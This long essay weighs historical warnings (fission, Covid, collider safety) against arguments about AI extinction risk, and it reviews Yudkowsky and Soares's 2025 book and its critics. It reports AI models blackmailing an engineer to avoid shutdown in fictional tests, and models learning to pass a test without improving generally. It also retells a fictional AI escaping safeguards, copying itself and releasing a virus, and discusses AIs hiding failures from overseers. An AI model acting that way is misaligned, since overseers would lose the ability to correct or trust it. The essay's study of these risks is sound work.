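Reports of his words differ. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) has him saying only that nobody could do it with the means and knowledge of the day, a condition that the journal *Nature* left out. He was discussing beams of protons, which his laboratory had recently begun firing at atoms. Nuclei repel protons, so very few hit their target, and the beam uses far more energy than the hits release. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a blog post on the episode, calls his remark perfectly reasonable as a judgement of that method.

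The post also describes the historian John Jenkin's theory that Rutherford knew neutrons might succeed where protons failed, and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Badash and colleagues suggest a simpler motive, his irritation at wild speculation in the newspapers. But they also report that in 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would release this energy until people had learned to live in peace, which fits Jenkin's theory better. If Jenkin is right, anyone who deferred to Rutherford's statement was not deferring to his real opinion.

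Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of splitting atoms would double at every step. Eighty doublings would split about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

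Rutherford's point about protons was no evidence against a chain reaction, but Szilard didn't know which element would sustain one. He first suggested beryllium, misled by an error in the published mass of helium. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements and couldn't raise the money. Experiments on indium also disappointed him, and on 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make it work. Weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin, and he cancelled the withdrawal. His colleagues had been right to doubt beryllium, but £2,000 would have been little to spend on finding out whether any element worked.

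### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep any work on a uranium chain reaction secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to speak to Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility that uranium released neutrons as it split, in which case a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

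People often tell this story to show that small chances of disaster matter. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*. He thinks Fermi's estimate of 10% was too low. He argues that it was too early to expect anyone to have demonstrated a chain reaction, even if one was possible, and that only an unknown physical fact could have ruled one out. He suspects that Fermi was trying to sound like a sober sceptic, and would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

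Yudkowsky tests any rule for judging huge dangers by asking whether following it would doom the planet if such a danger were real. A rule that gives every alarming claim a tiny probability fails, because people following it would also dismiss the true claims. Dismissing real dangers is a serious fault, but it is the only kind of error the test detects. A rule that treated every alarm as probably true would pass, even though people following it would spend their effort on imaginary dangers.

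Readers of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* objected that Fermi's 10% was about whether uranium released neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. One of them quoted Fermi's colleague Herbert Anderson, who later wrote that nothing then known guaranteed that it did. There was some reason to expect neutrons, because Szilard saw at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would be too heavy for their charge and would have to shed some. But a chain reaction also needed enough neutrons. Later that year, an experiment inclined Szilard and Fermi to think that uranium mixed with water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist pointed out that the mixture would absorb too many neutrons. So 10% was probably too low, but Yudkowsky goes too far in calling a chain reaction the default expectation.

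Fermi's 10% estimate also did less harm than the story suggests. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, on 3 March 1939, took a single afternoon to observe the neutrons with a colleague. Fermi had set up his own experiment despite his doubts. The two men disagreed more about precautions. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

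Yudkowsky and Soares retell the episode in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their 2025 book, and write that Fermi lost the argument about secrecy. In Szilard's account, Fermi at first gave way to the majority but insisted on publishing after a French team did. The head of the department sided with Fermi, and both Columbia teams' results appeared in April 1939. Szilard was right about the danger but did not get the secrecy he wanted that spring.

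### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky used the same history in 2017 against people who wanted to wait for a clear sign of AGI before working on alignment. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people want to look calm, so they wait for others to react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everybody leave without embarrassment. He expected many signs of AGI but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people would always be able to dispute what a sign meant.

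Yudkowsky also argued that an invention can feel decades away until just before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Fermi built the first working reactor less than four years after saying "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction. A problem feels equally hard to someone who doesn't see how to solve it, whether the solution is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is poor evidence about timing. This also counts against confident predictions that AGI is near. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people said "fifty years" about flight when it really was fifty years away. Commercial fusion power has likewise been predicted to be a few decades away since the middle of the last century.

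He predicted that people would feel foolish saying AGI was near until shortly before it arrived. That now looks wrong, unless AGI is very close. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing superintelligence in public, and more than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. His claim that the signs would remain disputable has held up better. METR measured a near doubling in the pace of research at one company, and well-informed people still disagree about what that implies.

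### Covid and the chance people ignored

By February 2020 the Chinese city of Wuhan was under lockdown, and nobody knew whether other countries could contain the new coronavirus. On 20 February a group of superforecasters put the chance of more than 200,000 reported cases worldwide within a month at 3%, and two weeks later they saw no reason to change that, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. The count had passed 200,000 when Good Judgment Open (2020) closed a public version of the question on 19 March. Investors did no better, since the US stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Epidemiologists also underestimated the spread. In March, a panel of them predicted on average 20,000 US cases by a date when the count was 122,653, as a commenter noted in *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*.

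Scott Alexander concluded in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that the scale of the Covid pandemic was very hard to foresee, and that the real failure was treating an unproven danger as no danger. Journalists told readers not to worry. He wrote that if they thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and wreck the economy, they should have made that the headline.

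Alexander illustrates the difference between belief and action with a survey he once ran on cryonics. Regular members of a forum, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. Those who signed up were no more optimistic, but they thought a 12% chance was worth paying for. His best example from 2020 is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who on 6 February wrongly called a nightmare pandemic unlikely, though possible, but rightly advised readers to stock up on essentials.

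A simple calculation supports him. If a precaution costs $1 and would halve a $100 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. At 10%, it saves five times its cost on average, and it is still worth taking at the superforecasters' 3%. A forecaster interviewed by UnHerd similarly advised preparing for the bad outcome at the edge of the forecast rather than the middle one.

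But Alexander supplied the 10% himself. He didn't know what probability the journalists had in mind, or whether they had one. If they would have said 0.5%, the precaution in the example wasn't worth taking by their own estimate, and they did fail at prediction. The superforecasters certainly failed at it, at least on this question.

It is also unclear whether outsiders judged Covid better than the experts did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, regretted not acting on warnings from people whose judgement he trusted, some of whom had no training in epidemiology. *Experts shmexperts* (2020) argues against trusting amateurs as much as epidemiologists, while granting that the experts' models rested on dubious assumptions. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, told Time that the experts had been very good at warning of the fundamental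 danger but perhaps less good at adapting as the crisis changed (quoted in Penn Today). Alexander thinks the outsiders who raised the alarm may have given the same probabilities as the experts and reacted to them more sensibly.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public warnings, applies similar reasoning to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The worse the possible disaster, the less evidence a warning needs before people should take it seriously. An obvious objection is that this would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good case for taking precautions if the probability is 5% or 10%, but it isn't evidence that the probability is 95%.

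### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole, or a strange form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused equally violent collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying anything. One influential analysis put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York below two in a billion per year.

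Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a number like that means. It is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The total risk of disaster is the risk if the experts are right plus the risk if they have made a mistake, each weighted by the probability of that case. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

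Such flaws are common enough to matter. The analysis for RHIC took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. A Mars probe was lost in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which two pieces of software used different units. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity helps keep it warm.

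The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only exist on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so finding the experts' mistake revealed no new danger.

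Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster must be below 1,000 in 6.5 billion, or about 0.000015%. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

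The result depends on that last probability, which nobody knows how to estimate. The expected loss is 65,000 lives if it is 10%, and less than one life if it is one in a million. A very low figure seems reasonable to me because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the thing dangerous, but that figure can't be derived from the formula.

The physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would keep an electric charge even if they didn't evaporate, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have shown the damage. This was a better answer than a smaller probability because each argument covers the possibility that the earlier ones fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but he can only have meant the risk if the physics was right. The chance of an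 error somewhere is far larger.

The LHC has since run for years without harm. This outcome was likely under every estimate, so it doesn't show whether the physicists' odds or the corrected ones were more accurate.

### The same formula applied to doom

Ord and colleagues note that their correction also lowers extremely high estimates. Sempere's doubts about concepts reduced an estimate of 90% to 56% in this way. Similarly, if an argument for a 95% chance of extinction has a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't, the overall estimate is 50%. The formula also applies to arguments for safety.

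| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |

If the sceptic trusts his argument as little as the pessimist trusts hers, he must raise his estimate about 26-fold. Even if he trusts it 90%, he must raise his estimate sixfold. A pessimist with a fallback estimate of 5% would have to be 94% sure that her argument was sound to keep an overall estimate of 90%, and that is a lot of confidence to place in any argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

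She could also dispute the fallback. MIRI's researchers think most goals a superintelligence might have would be bad for humans, so they would expect considerable danger even if some of their detailed reasoning failed. Or she could offer a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first, as the LHC physicists did. If two independent arguments each had a 50% chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, would establish a 95% risk, her estimate would rise from 50% to 72.5%.

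### The alarms that failed

People who warn about AI often cite fission and Covid. Others cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, and food production grew faster than the population as farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

Nuclear physics also had false alarms, which some physicists correctly dismissed at the time. Badash and colleagues quote the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston considered whether an experiment could set off all the water on the planet, but thought it too unlikely to take seriously. Rutherford told a friend that he slept soundly, because if this were possible, it would have happened long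 ago.

It can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false, even afterwards. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci publicised an official warning that Ebola could reach a million cases within months, but there were about 30,000. In 2020 she was among the first to urge Americans to prepare for Covid. Alexander doesn't count Ebola against her, partly because warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. They may well have, but someone who always used this excuse could never count any alarm as false.

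Counting such cases is a poor way to judge how often warnings are right, because people remember alarms that came true and forget most of the others. Suppose 1,000 people warn of new disasters and 20 of them are right. If 90% of the correct warnings become famous but only 2% of the mistaken ones do, history books will contain about 18 correct warnings and 20 mistaken ones. A reader would conclude that almost half of warnings come true, when only 2% do. Stories of experts who wrongly dismissed a danger mislead in the same way, since people rarely tell stories about a physicist who called an idea nonsense and was right. Estimating the real rate would require a list of warnings compiled before their outcomes were known.

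### When reassurance or alarm proved right

The cases help show what kind of evidence the people who turned out to be right had. Expert reassurance was most reliable when similar events had already happened in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years before anyone built a particle collider, and the Earth had never exploded by itself. The same reasoning could not rule out an atomic bomb, because engineers purify and arrange uranium in ways that hardly ever occur in nature. It can't rule out danger from a superintelligence either, since that would also be engineered into a form not found in nature.

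Reassurances were least reliable when they described the present but people took them as forecasts. Rutherford was right about the proton beams of his day. In early 2020 people said there was no reason to panic because the US had only ten cases. The count was correct, but it had little bearing on what would happen by April. The claim that today's AI systems are too limited to threaten anyone has the same weakness.

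The warnings that proved right identified a definite mechanism, and little time or human reaction came between the warning and the result. Szilard could look for neutrons in an afternoon, the virus was already spreading, and the shuttle was about to launch. Ehrlich also identified a mechanism, but the famines he predicted would happen only if farmers and governments failed for years to find more food.

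The argument that AGI threatens extinction has some of the strengths of Szilard's. It includes a specific mechanism, and researchers can already test parts of it, such as whether training produces unintended aims. Its last steps are more like Ehrlich's, because they depend on people failing to respond well enough to trouble they see coming. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would leave them no time to respond. That may be correct, but nobody can test it with a quick experiment like Szilard's, which needed only a gram of radium.

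## The case for near-certainty in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented MIRI's case to general readers in a short book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. In *Resources for Introduction*, part of a long online supplement, they say they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument on its own, so critics can fairly complain when a step is missing.

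The claim is conditional, so someone who accepted it completely could still have a moderate p(doom) if she expected governments to ban the technology. If a superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, but there is a 50% chance that nobody ever builds one, the overall risk is 47.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies were training their leading models on tens of thousands.

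### The argument in seven steps

Reviewing the book for the national security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives a clear account of the reasoning. It follows the same lines as MIRI's *The Problem*, with more about how training shapes what an AI wants:

1. AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and no law of physics prevents it, so someone will eventually succeed unless governments step in.
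2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can look at the numbers and tell what it will do.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. A chess engine protects its queen because that helps it win.
4. Those wants won't be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and the result was people who crave ice cream.
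5. A superintelligence could satisfy almost any such wants more efficiently without humans around.
6. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
7. Developers get only one try.

Critics mostly accept that companies are attempting this and that training is opaque. They disagree about what training makes an AI want and how many tries there will be. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor and wrote a master's thesis on neural networks in 1993, says in his *Book Review* that the book's arguments are relatively weak where they differ most from mainstream experts' views. He suggests reading it with Clarke's First Law in mind: a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, but very probably wrong when calling something impossible. McCluskey takes the book's warnings about what AI might do seriously, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares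 dismiss some safety strategies too confidently.

### Does the chess analogy work?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by saying that some endpoints are easy to predict even when the path is not. Besides the chess player who faces a much stronger opponent, they give two examples from the book's introduction that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*: any one lottery ticket buyer will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even if nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will end up.

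These examples are a good answer to the common objection that nobody should expect extinction from AI unless they can explain exactly how it would happen. Being unable to explain exactly how an ice cube will melt is a bad reason to bet that it won't.

But each of these predictions also rests on a lot of knowledge. In chess, a player's rating summarises the results of earlier games. If one player is rated d points above another, her expected share of the points is

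1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, and an 800-point gap gives her 99%. The formula works because people have played huge numbers of games under the same rules, with both players starting with the same pieces and trying to win.

None of this is guaranteed with a superintelligence. A chess engine left with only its king can't win, however well it plays, and Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Humans start with the factories, the laboratories and the off switches. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer gives a good reply from her experience as a parent. Plans to contain a superintelligence remind her of five-year-olds staging a cookie raid without knowing enough to see what will give them away. She adds that people already paste text from AI systems into their computers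 and run it unsupervised, so a superintelligence would probably have plenty of ways to act.

The analogy therefore makes step 6 quite believable, but it does not support the earlier steps, because in chess the opponent is known to want to win. A grandmaster teaching a child could beat her in twenty moves but may not want to. Whether a superintelligence would oppose humanity similarly depends on its aims.

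Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about those aims is more like the ice cube example. They say an AI with strange purposes wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, just as people don't happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. Hardly any possible aims include human survival, so a system is unlikely to end up with one that does.

Counting works for ice because heat shuffles the molecules without favouring the arrangements that make up a solid cube, but training favours some results because developers reward the behaviour they want. Suppose only one in a million possible sets of aims is safe for humans, but training is a million times more likely to produce any given safe set than any given unsafe one. The chance of a safe system is then about 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and we can't find them by counting possible aims. The chess analogy alone can't justify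 near-certainty, since most of the doubt is about what training does.

### What the extinction story is for

Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable. It escapes its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and gains access to biological laboratories. It then releases a virus that seems mild but causes many rare cancers, so that people turn to AI for cures. Later it makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

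Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the story of Sable isn't a prediction. They included it because a concrete story can persuade people in ways that dry argument can't. They accept that the whole sequence is very unlikely, even if each choice they made looks plausible. Where they could, they gave Sable several options at once, to suggest that the story ends badly whichever one works.

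As with Critch and Tsimerman's stories, showing that one detail is far-fetched does little to weaken the case. McCluskey found some of the details implausible and expects a real takeover to look more mundane, with persuasion, blackmail and captured drones. He doubts that anyone could write a really convincing version, because a superintelligence would combine such methods in ways too complex for a human to follow.

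Kraus's objection is more serious, because it concerns assumptions that most versions of the story need. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. People could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past, for example with better security at the company or the laboratories. Kraus found this carelessness especially hard to believe in a world where AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Sable does.

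That world arrived within a year of his review. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. By then at least one leading company had been testing its models for misalignment during training, and METR had spent weeks examining its internal data. Kraus was right that real developers would be more careful than Sable's, but this doesn't show that their tests would catch a system trying to pass them.

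### Will training produce alien aims?

The claim that AI systems are grown is the book's main evidence that they will have strange aims. Collier objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand and argued that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. If that is still the reason, she says, the way engineers build today's systems is irrelevant. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when these support the conclusion and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't.

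This suggests that the change in technology hasn't tested their view as one might expect. If hand-written programs and trained networks both lead to the same forecast, neither should make anyone much more confident in it. That doesn't show the forecast is wrong, because an old conclusion can have a new justification.

Collier also argues that training AI on human writing might make it less alien. When chatbots have behaved badly, their motives have mostly been familiar. They flatter users because flattery keeps people using the product. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist, but developers have since made such outbursts very rare. Kraus adds that evolution is a poor model for training because engineers can pause training, run tests and change course, whereas no engineer oversaw evolution.

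Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that today's systems look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He cites an example from the book's online supplement, in which developers train a robot to paint a barn red. The robot may end up liking red barns, but it may also like smooth arm movements, bright colours or looks of approval. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn during training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a more powerful system.

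Both sides expected today's chatbots to behave well, so that behaviour can't settle whether developers can safely shape what an AI wants. The reviewer for The Argument was unsure about this question before she read the book and remained unsure afterwards.

An AI's aims might also differ from ours without being fatal to us. The news site Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never satisfactorily explain why different goals must lead to extermination, when humans have kept monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of taking land and timber. This is a good reply, but endangered monkeys are still alive, so it supports a prediction of disaster better than one of certain extinction.

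### What experiments on training have found

Researchers can test part of this by training a model on one kind of situation and watching how it behaves in another. A case study by Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then looked for training that would stop older versions of Anthropic's model Claude from behaving this way.

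One method was to train the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. But training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test and not on separate audits.

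The first result counts against the idea that training can teach only narrow habits. The second is what Harms would expect, because the model learned to do well on the test without improving more generally. A company that used only the direct method and checked only the first test would have thought it had solved the problem.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view deserves some extra weight because Anthropic would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

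These findings give reason to worry more than an optimist who trusts ordinary training would, but they also count against the view that training is hopeless. They concern models that people can still test and retrain. No one knows how well the better methods would work on a superintelligence, which is a reason to avoid estimates near 99% or near zero.

### Can weaker AI help to align stronger AI?

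Kraus thinks the most important reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too intelligent to trust. They accept that weaker systems could help researchers see what is wrong inside a model, but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They also claim that humans can't tell good proposed solutions from bad ones.

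Part of the evidence for that last claim comes from Yudkowsky's disagreements. In an interview that Harms quotes, he says that effective altruists have argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. He asks how people who can't tell which of two honest humans is right could check the work of an alien that might be lying.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to hand alignment research over to AI. A computer can check each line of a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for a claim that a new training method will still work on a more powerful system. Yet the argument also undermines near-certainty, because if informed people have listened to both men for a decade and can't tell who is right about alignment, an outsider has little basis for being 95% sure that Yudkowsky is.

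McCluskey agrees that telling good solutions from bad ones is the hardest part, but is more hopeful about it. He expects AI to become superhuman at prediction before it becomes superhuman at pursuing goals, and thinks such systems could advise people on which strategies are risky. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the two abilities can't be separated for long. The Argument's reviewer calls this one of the book's unstated premises and thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about it. Many people instead imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that still only answers questions.

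Harms responds that companies are not heading for such systems, because they are making their chatbots increasingly able to act on their own. He is right about the industry's direction, but what companies choose to sell doesn't show that an advanced AI without long-term goals is impossible. Kraus makes the more modest claim that it is hard to rule out a system capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Even a fair chance of such a system is incompatible with near-certain doom, unless the ideas would come too late or nobody would use them.

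### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only when it is too far away to repair. Engineers can test a Mars probe on Earth, but conditions on Mars are different. Similarly, they argue, researchers can study weak AI safely, but the first system able to kill everyone will be in a situation that no earlier system was in.

Collier thinks this depends on a "fast takeoff", the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008. The book mentions it in two sentences of the introduction and doesn't defend it. Without such a jump, each new system would resemble the one before, and developers could learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky has told her that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff, and she disagrees. She also recalls that he once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of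 Einstein in almost no time, whereas it has spent years in between. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return.

However slowly AI improves, there is only one first time that a system is really dangerous. The risk at that point depends on whether methods that are going to fail do so visibly while systems are still weak. Suppose ten generations of AI separate today's systems from the first really dangerous one, and at each step alignment has a 5% chance of breaking down. If developers notice and repair every early failure, only the last step can kill anyone, and the chance of survival is 95%. If failures stay hidden until the end, all ten steps must go well, and the chance of survival is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

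So gradual progress helps a lot if failures are visible, but much less if an AI can hide them. Yudkowsky is right that slow progress alone wouldn't refute him. But he and Soares need to show that failures would stay hidden through many generations of AI, and most of their reviewers didn't think they had shown this.

### A blogger's five ways out

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigned probabilities to doubts like these. Harms, in a long reply, quotes five ways humanity might escape, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ways having failed.

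| Way out | Chance it works | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligence that acts on its own | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align it | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-disasters lead people to shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He calls a risk as high as 2.6% insane. He thinks misaligned AI is much more likely to kill his readers than a car accident is, and he urges them to work on alignment.

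Harms says the calculation commits the multiple-stage fallacy, the error that Soares suspected in Carlsmith's estimate. He complains that the second and third ways out overlap, because many of the "better methods" are forms of training and testing that must already have failed by that stage. He also objects that a shutdown requires an AI to do something frightening, people to notice, and governments to unite, win and keep the ban in place. If each of those five steps has an 80% chance, a shutdown has only a 33% chance. Harms knows that this is the kind of multiplication he objects to, since he is quoting the blogger's own example back at him.

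Recalculating the total shows which objections matter most.

| Change to the blogger's figures | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.6% |
| A superintelligence could certainly defeat humanity | 3.2% |
| A shutdown has a 33% chance | 4.4% |
| The two alignment steps count as one, with a 70% chance | 8.6% |
| All three changes | 18% |
| The first two changes, and no alignment method works | 61% |

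The second row shows that the chess analogy would add 0.6 percentage points if it were completely convincing. Harms's main corrections make the blogger's estimate several times higher, but still not close to 90%. Only giving up on alignment raises it above 50%. In most of the remaining 39%, people ban the technology or shut it down, and Harms would count a ban as agreement with the book.

He makes that point about the blogger's original figures too. Someone who expects humanity to stop in time hasn't said what would happen if it didn't. Without the first and fourth ways out, the figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is the better number to compare with the book's title. Harms says that anyone who puts the risk below 5% if a superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed, and the blogger's 7.2% is slightly above that threshold.

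### Arguing for a claim without a number

Harms also thinks critics who call the book overconfident have misunderstood it. The book argues that a superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. Harms says a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would be making a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial subject should leave anyone so confident. Their own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

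It is sensible to judge an argument by its steps before asking how sure its supporters are. But years of failed research can't do much to persuade a reader who hasn't seen the work. She has to take Yudkowsky's word for what it shows, so Garfinkel's question about his record applies here too. A failed search is also weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Szilard, for example, gave up on the chain reaction weeks before he heard that uranium could split.

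Harms then turns the charge of overconfidence back on the blogger, who he says is more extreme than the average expert and arguably more confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. A risk of 2.6% means odds of about 37 to 1 against doom, while someone at 95% is giving only 19 to 1 in favour of it. Yudkowsky himself, however, seems to be more confident than the blogger. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure (99 to 1) of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though he adds that Yudkowsky dislikes giving such numbers because his have been so unstable. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. In any case, measuring extremeness this way treats 50% as neutral, which is as arbitrary here as it was in Alexander's bloxor example.

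A commenter disputed the comparison with experts by citing the median of 5% from the large survey of AI researchers, which is close to the blogger's 2.6%. But the 5% covers misuse as well as misalignment, and the blogger puts another 8% on people using AI to cause a catastrophe, so his total of roughly 10% is above the median. His 2.6% is well below the survey's separate median of 10% for losing control of AI. Harms is therefore right about misalignment, but the blogger is more worried about AI as a whole than the typical researcher in the survey. An estimate above 90% is much further from either median than the blogger's estimates are.

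### Gowers and the layers of argument

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he came to the book without a settled view. Jacob Tsimerman, who had helped classify the ways AI could kill everyone, won a Fields Medal in summer 2026 and announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried to be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted many people to think about the risk. He notes that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would save more than eight million lives on average.

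He had been avoiding the subject because he was afraid that if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. He had similarly once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people told him it would make him a vegetarian. When another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, he read it within 24 hours. He found it better than the reviews had led him to expect, and useful for organising his thoughts.

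Gowers describes debates like this one as having layers. The first layer is the objections people think of when they first hear a claim, the next is the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when someone denies climate change with a first-layer argument whose answer takes two seconds to look up, but admits that his own arguments against extinction risk were of that kind until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released, and he suspects this was mainly because he had so little to offer beyond the first layer.

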